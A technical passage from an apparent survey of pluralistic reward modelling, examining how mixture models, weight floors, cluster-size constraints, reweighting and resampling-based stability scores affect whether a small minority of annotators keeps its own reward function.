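The term acts as a kind of floor. If the router minimizes the loss exactly, each head's weight on any prompt is at least about 10% in a model with two heads, or about 1.4% in a model with ten. Even a head that assigns nearly zero probability to every recorded verdict gets this much weight, so a weight of that size is not evidence that a group exists.

In the theory behind MiCRo, Shen and colleagues also use a minimum share, but as an assumption about people: each subpopulation has a share of at least some $\rho > 0$ on every prompt. Their bound on the error of a single reward function contains the term $2\rho K$ multiplied by a measure of how much the groups' scores differ. For two groups with a minority of 5%, the multiplier is 0.2, and it approaches zero as the minority's share does. The training procedure neither estimates nor enforces $\rho$.

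The protection weakens in MiCRo's second stage, which has no entropy term. In this stage, the router learns to use extra information about what the user wants. For each example, the algorithm multiplies each head's current weight by $\exp(-\text{loss}/\tau)$, rescales the weights, and trains the router to reproduce them. Most of the experiments used a temperature $\tau$ of 0.001. At that temperature, if one head's loss on an example is 0.01 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by a factor of about 22,000.

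Shen and colleagues varied the number of heads and the number of examples for training the router, but not the coefficient of the entropy term. Accuracy stayed stable when they used more heads than necessary, and the redundant heads tended to get low weights. They also compared MiCRo with a mixture whose weights were the same for every prompt. With prompt-dependent weights, the best head for each criterion was on average 5.5% more accurate on RPR and 1.1% more accurate on HelpSteer2, two datasets that rate answers on several criteria. This comparison tests the router, so it doesn't isolate the entropy term.

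The data also suited a preference for equal weights. Each of RPR's nine criteria supplied between 9% and 14% of the training pairs, and each of HelpSteer2's five criteria supplied between 9% and 29%. Results on these datasets therefore don't show whether the method can keep a group that supplies only 1% or even 5% of the pairs.

In a retest, Li and colleagues trained MiCRo, MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO on rankings by four criteria and measured how often each method put a ranking in the right cluster. MiCRo scored 26.6%, MaxMin-RLHF 27.2% and EM-DPO 26.9%, where random guessing would give about 25%. These low scores call for some caution, because Li and colleagues were comparing the methods with their own and used a language model of only 0.6 billion parameters. But the three methods scored almost the same even though one pulls the cluster weights toward equality, another has no weights and the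 third estimates them, which suggests that the weights were not the main obstacle.

### Leaks from the rest of the population

The method that Kim and colleagues call PREC (2026) keeps the mixing weights fixed and changes the refit instead. Each user goes to the most probable cluster. Then every cluster's reward function is refitted to all users, with user $i$'s data weighted by

$$\omega_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if user } i \text{ belongs to cluster } k,\\ \nu & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

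The leak $\nu$ was 0.05 in the experiments. With no leak, the method is ordinary hard assignment, and a leak close to 1 would give every cluster the same data. Soft EM also gives non-members some weight, but the amount depends on their answers. In the invented population, someone who chose the first answer three times has a responsibility of 0.002 for the minority cluster under soft EM. A leak of 0.05 gives that person 28 times as much influence.

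Because there are so many non-members, a small leak can add up. If a cluster has $m$ of $n$ users, non-members supply a share of its training weight equal to

$$\frac{\nu(n-m)}{m + \nu(n-m)}.$$

With a leak of 0.05, a cluster of 10 people out of 200 gets a total weight of 10 from its members and 9.5 from the other 190 people, so about half its training weight comes from non-members. For a cluster of 2 out of 200, the share is 83%. Kim and colleagues had only 30 users and at most five clusters. A typical cluster of six would have received 17% of its training weight from non-members, so their choice of 0.05 doesn't carry over to a small cluster in a large population. Keeping the non-member share to 10% for a cluster of 10 out of 200 requires a leak of about 0.006.

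In the invented population, a leak of 0.05 would undo even a perfect assignment. The first refit moves the minority cluster's probability of choosing the first answer from 0.7 to 0.51, because its training data now mix the two groups almost equally. If the fixed mixing weights match the true shares, the cluster has four members after the next assignment, then between one and two, then none. If the weights are all equal, the cluster takes in more and more majority annotators and settles at about 76 people, 10 of them from the minority.

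This is a harsh case because the groups disagree on every comparison. A leak involves the same trade-off as pooling data. Where the groups agree, it lets the small cluster learn from 200 people instead of 10.

The experiments used four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, and simulated users. The users weighted three qualities differently, including stable posture and energy efficiency, and each labeled 50 or 100 short movements good or bad. Kim and colleagues trained one policy per cluster and measured how well it served each user. They compared results with the leak and with it set to zero, averaging over models with two, three and five clusters. They also repeated the comparison without their pretrained encoder, a network that learns to represent the robot's movements before training on any labels. The table gives the average score of the worst-served 30% of users,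 where higher is better.

| Robot | Pretrained encoder, no leak | Pretrained encoder, leak | Ordinary encoder, no leak | Ordinary encoder, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.555 | 0.545 |
| Ant | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.141 |
| Hopper | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.510 |
| Walker2d | 0.364 | 0.481 | 0.188 | 0.425 |

With the pretrained encoder, the leak helped on all four robots, but the gain was large only on Walker2d. With the ordinary encoder, it helped on two and hurt on the other two. The worst-served 30% may be spread over several clusters, so the scores don't show directly whether the leak preserved a small cluster.

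Kim and colleagues prove that each round of their algorithm never worsens a single objective, provided that the mixing weights stay fixed. Their proof doesn't cover Dirichlet smoothing of the weights or procedures that reassign users to balance the clusters. It also doesn't establish whether the final clusters match real groups. An algorithm can keep improving its objective while the minority cluster empties, as in the example above.

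### Forcing annotators into a cluster

A cluster with a weight floor can still end up with no members under hard assignment if nobody's answers fit it well enough. A minimum size constraint prevents this. *Constrained K-Means Clustering* (Bradley, Bennett and Demiriz, 2000) required every cluster to contain at least a set number of points, because K-means often produced clusters with few or no points, especially with ten or more dimensions and at least 20 clusters. In preliminary tests on real datasets, the constrained method was less likely than K-means to get stuck in poor solutions.

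For annotators, the assignment step becomes

$$\min_{z} \sum_{i,k} z_{ik}\, c_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k z_{ik} = 1, \;\; \sum_i z_{ik} \ge m, \;\; z_{ik} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The variable $z_{ik}$ is 1 if annotator $i$ goes to cluster $k$, and the cost $c_{ik} = -\ln \eta_k - \sum_j \ln P_k(a_{ij})$ is high when the cluster gives that annotator's answers low probability. The Python package *K-Means clustering constrained with minimum and maximum cluster size* (PyPI) solves the K-means version as a minimum-cost flow problem. Each point sends one unit through a network to a cluster, and the algorithm finds the routing with the lowest total cost that gives every cluster at least its minimum.

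With two clusters, the constraint adds people to the small cluster, best fit first, until it reaches the minimum size. This has the same effect as raising the cluster's mixing weight just enough to reach that size. The table shows the effect of different minimum sizes on the invented population, again with the true reward functions and a starting weight of 0.05.

| Minimum size | Minority members | Majority annotators | Weight with the same effect | Refitted probability of the first answer |
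|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 9.5 | 30.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 90.1 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Even when the minimum cluster size equals the true number of minority annotators, the cluster includes only 6.8 of them, because some majority annotators fit it better than some of its real members. The constraint would fill the cluster even if all 200 people shared one preference.

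The last row shows balanced assignment, which makes all clusters the same size. Developers can compute it by optimal transport, which finds how to move material from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each annotator is a source with one unit, and each cluster is a destination that must receive exactly $n/K$ units. A common variant adds an entropy term, which lets an annotator's unit split between clusters and makes the problem faster to solve. In the invented population, balanced assignment puts practically the whole minority in one cluster, but majority annotators outnumber them there, so the cluster's reward function predicts that its members prefer the second answer.

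*Size Matters* recommends fixing cluster sizes to make K-means less sensitive to outliers. This can be a disadvantage for a small group of annotators, because ten people who answer unlike everyone else look a lot like outliers, and equal cluster sizes prevent them from forming their own cluster.

### Load balancing across experts

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, use a much weaker form of balancing to learn rewards for simulated robots from the labels of up to 100 annotators. Their model has four reward experts. A router looks at the robot's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its movements, and gives each expert $k$ a weight $g_k$. The training loss includes a load-balancing penalty on the average weights in a batch of training examples:

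$$0.01 \times \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left( \bar g_k - \tfrac14 \right)^2.$$

If one expert received all the weight, the penalty would be 0.0075. With four heads, the same collapse would raise MiCRo's loss by 0.69 compared with equal weights. The weaker penalty allows substantial imbalance: if one expert had a 5% share and the other three split the rest equally, it would add only about 0.0005. The penalty also applies to the batch average, so the router can send each trajectory to a single expert as long as the totals are roughly even, whereas MiCRo's term penalizes this specialization on every prompt.

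The small penalty seems enough to prevent collapse. Yuan and colleagues report that without it, the router sent nearly everything to one expert within the first 1,000 of 10,000 training epochs.

But the surviving experts do not correspond to groups of annotators. The router's input doesn't include who gave a label, so the model makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair of trajectories. Yuan and colleagues suggest that one expert specialized in a stable gait and another in forward progress, which are criteria that any annotator might apply. On tasks where annotators mostly agreed, they say, the router gave the experts nearly equal weights, so every expert was in use even though there was little disagreement to represent. On one of these tasks, opening a door, the robot succeeded 74.7% of the time with the mixture, compared with 80.8% with a single-expert model.

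### Choosing a floor

The best reason to choose a particular floor is outside knowledge of a group's size. If an earlier survey of similar people found that 5% consistently wanted shorter answers, a floor slightly below 0.05 keeps the fitted weights from accidentally contradicting that finding. A Dirichlet prior can use the same survey more flexibly, by adding the surveyed people to the expected number of annotators in each cluster as if they were annotators too. Census figures justify a floor less well, since people in the same demographic group may not share preferences about AI answers.

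A developer might also set the floor at the smallest cluster that could support a usable reward function. If fitting one takes data from at least 10 people, a floor of 0.05 makes sense for 200 annotators. This is a practical limit, not evidence that a group of that size exists. A floor also shouldn't be used to express how much a group matters morally, because the mixing weight affects who counts as a member. Raising it to give a minority more influence also assigns other people to the minority's cluster.

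If the floor is above the group's true share, the model must fill the difference with people from other groups. The table shows the result for the invented population when soft EM starts from the correct reward functions and runs to convergence. Membership is total responsibility, measured in people.

| Floor | Total membership | From the minority | From the majority | Fitted probability of the first answer |
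|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 11.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.20 | 38.0 | 7.8 | 30.3 | 0.51 |

At a floor of 0.20, the cluster's reward function gives the two answers almost equal rewards, although every minority annotator clearly prefers one. The log-likelihood is only about 2 units lower than with the correct parameters, a difference that a standard likelihood-ratio test can barely detect.

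A more direct check is to remove the floor after the early rounds. If the cluster's weight then drops well below the old floor, the constraint was keeping it high. In this example, the weight would drift back toward 0.05 and the fitted probability toward 0.7. The drift would be slow, so a developer who stopped a few rounds after removing the floor could still mistake the floor's effect for a property of the annotators.

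## What changes when underrepresented annotators count for more?

Reweighting multiplies each annotator's term in the training loss by a weight, so some people's answers influence the fit more than others'. A weight floor raises a cluster's share without changing how much each person's data count. Developers use reweighting for three purposes that rest on different assumptions.

### Equal annotators, matched populations and equal groups

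Ordinary training weights every comparison equally, so people who label more have more influence. If one of the 200 annotators had labeled 1,000 comparisons instead of 10, that person would supply a third of the data. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator labeled gives every annotator the same total weight. This assumes that people who label more don't deserve more influence, and that the developer recruited a fair sample. It can't help a group with few members among the recruits. In the invented population, everyone labels ten comparisons, so the reweighting changes nothing.

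Population weights correct the recruiting. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a population's answers as a sum over groups,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g s_g \, P(y \mid x, g),$$

where $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population. If the minority makes up 10% of users but only 5% of annotators, each minority annotator gets a weight of 2 and each majority annotator about 0.95. The developer has to know everyone's group and the true shares, and has to assume that the members who signed up answer like those who didn't. The groups also mustn't overlap. Even then, matching the total is a weak test. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups that choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups is badly wrong about both and still predicts the overall 0.5 exactly.

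A developer can also give every group the same total weight, whatever its size. This assumes that groups have equal claims on the model, a moral judgment that no survey can confirm. The result also depends on how the developer divides annotators into groups. With one majority group and one minority group, the minority gets half the total weight, but if the developer splits the majority in two, the minority's share drops to a third.

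### The cost in variance

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it leans on fewer people. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the 10 minority annotators and the 190 majority annotators each get half the total weight, one minority annotator counts as much as 19 majority annotators, and the effective sample size falls from 200 to 38. The table compares this with milder weights. The third column gives the probability that a single reward function would learn to assign to the first answer.

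| Minority's share of the weight | Weight of a minority annotator relative to a majority one | Pooled probability of the first answer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no reweighting) | 1 | 0.32 | 200 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.34 | 190 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 0.38 | 136 |
| 50% (equal say) | 19 | 0.50 | 38 |

Correcting a moderate recruiting error therefore reduces precision only a little, but giving groups equal say raises the standard error of the pooled probability from 0.010 to 0.024.

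Giving the groups equal say also makes a single reward function assign the two answers the same reward, although everyone in the population prefers one or the other. The average loss per comparison improves from 0.91 to 0.69 for the minority and worsens from 0.61 to 0.69 for the majority, so both groups end up with the loss expected from a coin toss. When groups have opposite preferences, reweighting can only change how a single reward function's errors are divided between them.

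### Where the weights act in a mixture

In a mixture, the weight belongs outside the logarithm:

$$\sum_i w_i \log\Big(\sum_k \eta_k \prod_j P_k(a_{ij})\Big).$$

The E-step then keeps its usual formula, and the M-step multiplies every responsibility by $w_i$. Weighting the individual answers instead would change the evidence about which cluster each annotator belongs to. Suppose a developer wants annotators to count equally and divides each person's log-likelihood by ten before the E-step. Ten answers then count as one, and someone who chose the first answer seven times out of ten gets a responsibility of 0.07 for the minority cluster instead of 0.61.

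Suppose next that the clusters share no parameters and the assignments are fixed. Multiplying the small cluster's log-likelihood by 19 doesn't move its maximum, so the cluster's best reward function stays the same. Weights that differ between members of the cluster do move the maximum, but a constant factor for the whole cluster can have an effect only through something else, such as shared parameters or assignments that change during training.

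The most important change is in the shared layers. When the clusters are output heads on one network, their gradients add up in the layers they share. Without reweighting, 95% of the comparisons that shape these layers come from the majority. Giving the minority more weight can make the shared layers represent features that only the minority cares about, but it also makes the gradients noisier for everyone.

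Regularization also makes a cluster's weight matter. Suppose the developer subtracts 5 times the squared reward difference from each cluster's log-likelihood, to discourage extreme rewards. With correct assignments, the majority's 1,900 comparisons outweigh this penalty, and its fitted probability of choosing the first answer is 0.304 instead of 0.3. The minority has only 100 comparisons, so the penalty pulls its probability from 0.7 down to 0.64. Giving the minority a weight of 19 brings its probability back to 0.696, but also removes most of the penalty's protection against noise, which a reward function with hundreds of parameters would need.

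A head trained on few comparisons may still be far from its optimum when training stops. Giving those comparisons larger weights can speed up its training under plain gradient descent. But Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it largely cancels the effect of multiplying a separate head's loss by a constant.

Finally, reweighting annotators changes the fitted mixing weights, which affect how annotators are assigned to clusters. If the developer's weights give the real minority half the total, then with enough data the fit still finds the correct probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, along with a mixing weight of 0.5. Majority annotators who happen to answer like the minority have little effect on the fit, because each counts only a nineteenth as much as a real minority member. A mixing-weight floor of 0.5 doesn't reduce their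 influence in this way. But the fitted 0.5 describes the reweighted sample, so the developer has to reset the mixing weight to 0.05 before using it to assign actual people.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

The weights discussed so far stay fixed during training. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead adjust them based on each group's loss. They assume every comparison has a group label, and they add the group to the prompt so that one policy can answer each group differently. They aim to minimize the worst-off group's loss, which is closely related to training a policy for its worst-served cluster.

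Every group $g$ has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to one. At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison from the pooled data, computes its DPO loss $\ell$ and updates the weight of the group it came from:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\!\left( s \, \frac{N}{N_g} \, \ell \right).$$

Here $s$ is a step size, $N$ is the number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from group $g$. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one, then updates the policy with a gradient step multiplied by $q_g N/N_g$. In the invented population, a minority comparison comes up once in 20 draws but counts 20 times as much, so the group's small size does not reduce its influence. A group's weight $q_g$ rises whenever its accumulated loss grows faster than the others'. For losses that are convex in the parameters, which covers training only the last layer of a language model, Ramesh and colleagues prove that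 the average policy's worst-group loss approaches the minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

They tested this on two simulated groups with 300 comparisons in total, against ordinary training and fixed weights inversely proportional to group size. When the groups differed only in size, the fixed weights did nearly as well as the adaptive ones, since imbalance was most of the problem. When the groups had equal sizes but different sets of responses, the fixed weights were all the same and had no effect. When the groups differed in both ways, the adaptive weights gave a clearly lower worst-group loss than either alternative. The responses determine how hard a group is to learn, which inverse-size weights don't account for. A few examples are enough when the two answers in a comparison are far apart in reward, but a group that mostly compares answers with similar rewards needs more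 training than its size suggests.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys. The adaptive weights improved the worst country's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. The model started out worst on the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list of countries. Japan had the most questions of the five (712, against 309 for China), so in that case inverse-size weights would have given the least weight to one of the two groups that needed help. The experiment compared the method only with unweighted training, so it doesn't show how fixed weights would have done on real surveys.

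### Results when the groups are known

Plain reweighting has since become a baseline for other methods. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, used it on two datasets in which 15% of users held minority preferences. Their reward model is a single network that takes a representation of the user and some of the user's past choices as input. The table shows its accuracy in percent. "Minority data only" means they continued training the ordinary model on the minority's comparisons alone.

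| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Minority reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority data only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Reweighting raised minority accuracy by three points on both datasets. Majority accuracy did not change on Personal-LLM but fell by two points on DSP, which lowered overall accuracy there by 1.3 points because the majority is so much larger. The third row puts all the weight on the minority, and it shows how much accuracy the minority was missing and how much a single network trades one group's accuracy for the other's. PAFO, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, avoids some of this trade-off by training a specialist model for each group and then training a single model to reproduce the specialists'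 reward differences. It still recovers less than a third of the minority's possible gain on Personal-LLM and about a third on DSP.

Overall accuracy can hide harm to a minority. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a medical prediction task in which a minority group, 20% of the population, had the condition more often than everyone else (13.5% against 10%). They applied standard fairness weights, which make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data. The share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The size of this effect doesn't carry over to reward models, because the study used a classification problem and a particular kind of weight. But applied to preference data, the same weights would erase the disagreement between groups before any clustering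 began. In the invented population, both groups would appear to choose the first answer 32% of the time.

Cultural preference optimization also uses weights, but it gives strong disagreement less influence. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained separate reward models for seven countries in PRISM, from Chile to Canada. They began with a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, and compared its scores with each choice that a country's annotators made. In its basic form, the method first discards the comparisons on which the global model agrees with the annotator. The rest get the weight

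$$W = \min\!\left( e^{\left(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^l)\right)/\beta},\; 1 \right),$$

where $y^w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global reward and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a choice to which the global model gives a probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.67, and one to which it gives 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. These weights differ from one comparison to the next, so they change a country's reward function even though each country has its own model.

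The next table shows average accuracy over the seven countries, in percent, with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The last column covers only the test comparisons on which the country's annotators disagree with the global model.

| Training on a country's comparisons | All test comparisons | Comparisons that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 0 by definition |
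| All, equal weights | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Contradicting ones only, equal weights | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| All, more weight on strong disagreement | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| All, less weight on strong disagreement | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Contradicting ones only, less weight on strong disagreement | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| The same method, with tuned settings | 63.4 | 28.7 |

As expected, putting more weight on disagreement taught the models more about each country's distinctive preferences but lowered their overall accuracy, because people in Chile or Canada share most of their preferences with everyone else. The recommended combination beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 points, or 1.3 after tuning. With Tülu 3, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, equal weights scored 62.9%, downweighting alone scored 63.0% and the full combination scored 61.4%.

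The gains look larger on GlobalOpinionQA. Oh and colleagues measured how closely the rewards matched the distribution of survey answers in four countries, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 89.7, compared with 83.0 for the global model. However, they tested only countries where the method had already done best on PRISM, and it still scored slightly below the global model for Australia. They also left ordinary fine-tuning out of the comparison.

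Oh and colleagues defend the lower weights by arguing that a choice that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be an error. Some of the data support this. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, an earlier anonymous draft of the same work, lists examples from the most extreme 5% of responses, including a crude, rambling message about a family Christmas and a serving suggestion that breaks off into program code. But the argument depends on real cultural differences being mostly subtle. If a country's annotators consistently held a view that the global model scored very low, these weights would reduce that view's influence as if it were an error.

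### When nobody knows the groups

Without group labels, a developer can estimate the weights from the fitted clusters, but errors in the cluster assignments then carry over into the weights that are supposed to improve them. In the earlier example, hard assignment left only about four people in the small cluster and put six minority annotators in the majority cluster. Giving both clusters equal total weight would make each of the four count 47 times as much as each of the six, although on average less than one person in the small cluster has different preferences from the six. The effective sample size would be about 16. The minority group as a whole would gain influence in any shared layers, but through its most extreme members. If the small cluster were spurious, its members would get the same increase in weight.

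The alternative is to skip clustering and give more weight to annotators whose answers the current model predicts badly. Members of a neglected group have high losses, but so do people who click at random. Suppose a reward model has learned the majority's preferences exactly. Its average loss is 0.61 on a majority annotator, 0.95 on a minority annotator who disagrees with the majority on every comparison, and 0.78 on someone who clicks at random. If the minority disagrees on only three comparisons in ten, its average loss is 0.71, which is lower than the random clickers'. It would have to disagree on more than half the comparisons to have a higher loss than they do.

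Chance makes the ranking worse. If 20 of the 190 majority annotators were careless and picked at random, taking everyone who chose the first answer at least seven times would select the 12 or so people with the highest losses. On average, 6.5 of them would belong to the minority, 3.4 would be careless majority annotators, and 1.8 would be ordinary majority annotators with unusual answers.

Adaptive weights like those of Ramesh and colleagues are especially risky here. No reward function can bring the loss on random answers below 0.69, so that loss stays high throughout training and the weights on careless annotators keep growing. For the minority, a suitable reward function would lower the loss to 0.61. The amount by which another reward function could reduce the loss on held-out answers is therefore a better signal than high loss. A developer can also show people the same comparison twice,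 since careless annotators contradict themselves more often.

### Asking for more labels instead

Reweighting makes the minority's 100 comparisons count for more, but it adds no information. New answers from people whose cluster is uncertain can correct a wrong assignment, which reweighting would only reinforce. In the invented population, someone who chose the first answer in seven of ten comparisons has a responsibility of 0.61 for the minority cluster. After ten more comparisons with typical answers, that would rise to about 0.98 if the person is in the minority and fall to about 0.05 if not. Collecting ten more comparisons from everyone who chose the first answer at least six times would involve about 17 people and 175 new comparisons. It would still miss one or two minority members whose first ten answers looked like the majority's.

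Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend such a labeling budget. They start with profiles of people, and a language model predicts every person's choices from the profile. The developer can then replace some predictions with the person's real answer. A person's utility $U_i$ is one minus the average squared error of the labels that will stand for them in training, with purchased labels counted as free of error. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is approximately proportional to

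$$e_{ij} \, w_i \, (U_i + 0.5)^{c-1},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the expected error of the current prediction, $w_i$ is a fixed priority and $c \le 1$ sets how much the method favors people whose preferences the labels represent badly. With $c = 1$ it doesn't favor them at all. With $c = -5$, an improvement for someone with a utility of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.87. The method estimates $e_{ij}$ by comparing the predictions with those of three other language models, and buys labels one at a time in order of value.

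In the experiments, a randomly chosen tenth of the people formed a target group. This table gives average utilities, in percent, for one collection of simulated people described as living in Africa, with a budget covering 20% of the comparisons.

| How the budget is spent | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
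| By value, equal priorities, c = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By value, double priority for the target group, c = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Priority for the target group raised its utility by four points and lowered everyone else's only slightly. Over four collections, doubling the priority while keeping $c = 1$ raised the target group's utility by 9 to 10 points and spent more than a third of the budget on a tenth of the people. Part of this gain is automatic because each purchased label counts as perfect.

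The effect was much smaller in the policies that Ding and colleagues trained on the labels. In the two collections where they varied the priorities, each measure of how well the policy predicted people's preferences changed by at most 0.13 points across four settings. Choosing comparisons by value instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. So finding the wrong predictions mattered more than deciding whose predictions to fix first.

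The target group was drawn at random, however, so its members shared no distinctive preferences. In a group with shared and unusual preferences, extra labels from one member could also improve the policy for the others, and priorities might matter more. The experiments also used existing dataset labels instead of collecting new ones, and the profiles identified each person in advance. A developer with only anonymous answers would have to set the priorities from responsibilities and update them as new answers arrived.

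## Can stability under resampling show which small clusters to keep?

A small cluster that describes a real group should reappear when the developer fits the model to another sample from the same population. Stability selection keeps the clusters that reappear. Unlike weight floors and reweighting, it does not change the fit itself. It gives the developer a reason to keep one small cluster and drop another, though that reason can be weak for a group of ten people.

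### Resampling people and refitting the model

New annotators are expensive, so developers imitate a new sample by resampling the old one:

1. Fit the mixture to all annotators and record each person's cluster.
2. Draw a random sample of the annotators, keeping all of each person's answers, and fit the same model to it.
3. Match each original cluster to the new cluster that resembles it most, because the numbering of clusters is arbitrary.
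4. Score the agreement and repeat from step 2, typically about 100 times.

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes several ways to draw the sample. A bootstrap sample draws 200 annotators with replacement, so some people appear more than once and each person has a 37% chance of being left out. Counting someone twice is the same as giving them an annotator weight of 2 outside the logarithm. A half-sample draws 100 different people. Small samples can destroy the structure the developer is looking for, while samples that hardly differ from the original make every clustering look stable. Von Luxburg says this trade-off is hard to quantify.

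The developer should resample annotators rather than individual comparisons, because the question is whether other annotators would have produced the same clusters. Resampling the 2,000 comparisons would leave nearly all 200 annotators in every sample, so the number of minority members would hardly vary, even though it would vary in a new sample of people.

Two clusterings must cover the same annotators to be comparable. This is easy with a mixture model because one E-step with the refitted reward functions can assign any annotator, including those left out of the resample. The usual comparison scores also require hard assignment, which places each annotator in a single cluster.

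### Random samples and random starts

A refit can differ from the original because the sample changed or because the algorithm started from a different point. Von Luxburg calls the small shifts caused by new samples "jittering" and the moves to a different solution "jumping". She suspects that jumps, which come mainly from random starts, affect stability more.

In the invented population, K-means with two clusters, applied to the number of times each annotator chose the first answer, can converge to three different cutoffs. The upper cluster contains everyone who chose it at least three, four or five times, which is about 127, 76 or 38 people respectively. The result depends on where K-means starts, even if the data never change.

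To measure the effect of starting points alone, the developer can refit the model to the original data from many starts. For each resample, the developer can then run many starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood, so that the remaining variation comes mostly from sampling. Starting every refit from the original solution takes less compute, but refits that began from the four-person cluster where hard assignment got stuck earlier would tend to return the same cluster and make it look reliable.

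### Scores for a whole clustering and for a single cluster

The Rand index $R$ is the share of all pairs of people on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both people together or by keeping them apart. It can be high by chance when one cluster is very large. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the average Rand index when people are shuffled at random between clusters of the same sizes. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

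Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, treat clustering as a prediction problem. They split the data into a training half and a test half, divide each into $k$ clusters, and use the training clusters to sort the people in the test half. If test cluster $A_j$ has $n_j$ members, the prediction strength is

$$\mathrm{ps}(k) = \min_{j} \; \frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)} \sum_{i \neq i' \in A_j} D_{ii'},$$

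where $D_{ii'}$ is 1 if the training clusters also put $i$ and $i'$ together and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of pairs in a test cluster that stay together, and the minimum picks out the worst cluster. Tibshirani and Walther average this over several random splits and choose the largest $k$ with a score above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9. They warn that halving the data tends to lower the score, and they found no advantage in using five parts instead of two.

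*Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007), by the statistician Christian Hennig, scores each cluster separately. For an original cluster $C$, restricted to the people in the resample, the score is

$$J(C) = \max_{C'} \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|},$$

where $C'$ runs over the new clusters. This is the Jaccard similarity, the number of people in both clusters divided by the number in either. A score above 0.5 means that the new cluster contains more than half of the old one, so no other new cluster can match it as well.

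*Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the R Documentation manual for Hennig's software, gives thresholds for a cluster's average score over bootstrap samples. A stable cluster should reach 0.75, and a highly stable one 0.85. Between 0.6 and 0.75 there may be a pattern, but who belongs to it is doubtful. A cluster below 0.6 shouldn't be trusted. In a single resample, a score of 0.5 or less means the cluster has dissolved.

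### What an overall score hides

Suppose the original fit separated the 10 minority annotators from the 190 others perfectly. The table shows the scores for three possible refits.

| Refit | Rand index | Adjusted Rand index | Minority's Jaccard score | Majority's Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minority dissolves into the majority | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ten majority annotators join the minority cluster | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
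| The majority splits in half and the minority stays intact | 0.55 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the minority dissolves, 18,000 of the 19,900 pairs are together as before, so the Rand index is 0.90. It is the same when the minority survives with ten extra members. The adjusted index differs between these two cases, but it is only 0.16 in the last row, where the minority cluster is perfectly stable. Only the separate Jaccard scores show which cluster is unstable.

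More clusters make the problem worse. Tibshirani and Walther point out that if there are ten real clusters and the algorithm is set to find eleven, it will split one of them and reproduce the other nine. An overall similarity score will then be about 0.9, which looks good even though one real cluster has been split.

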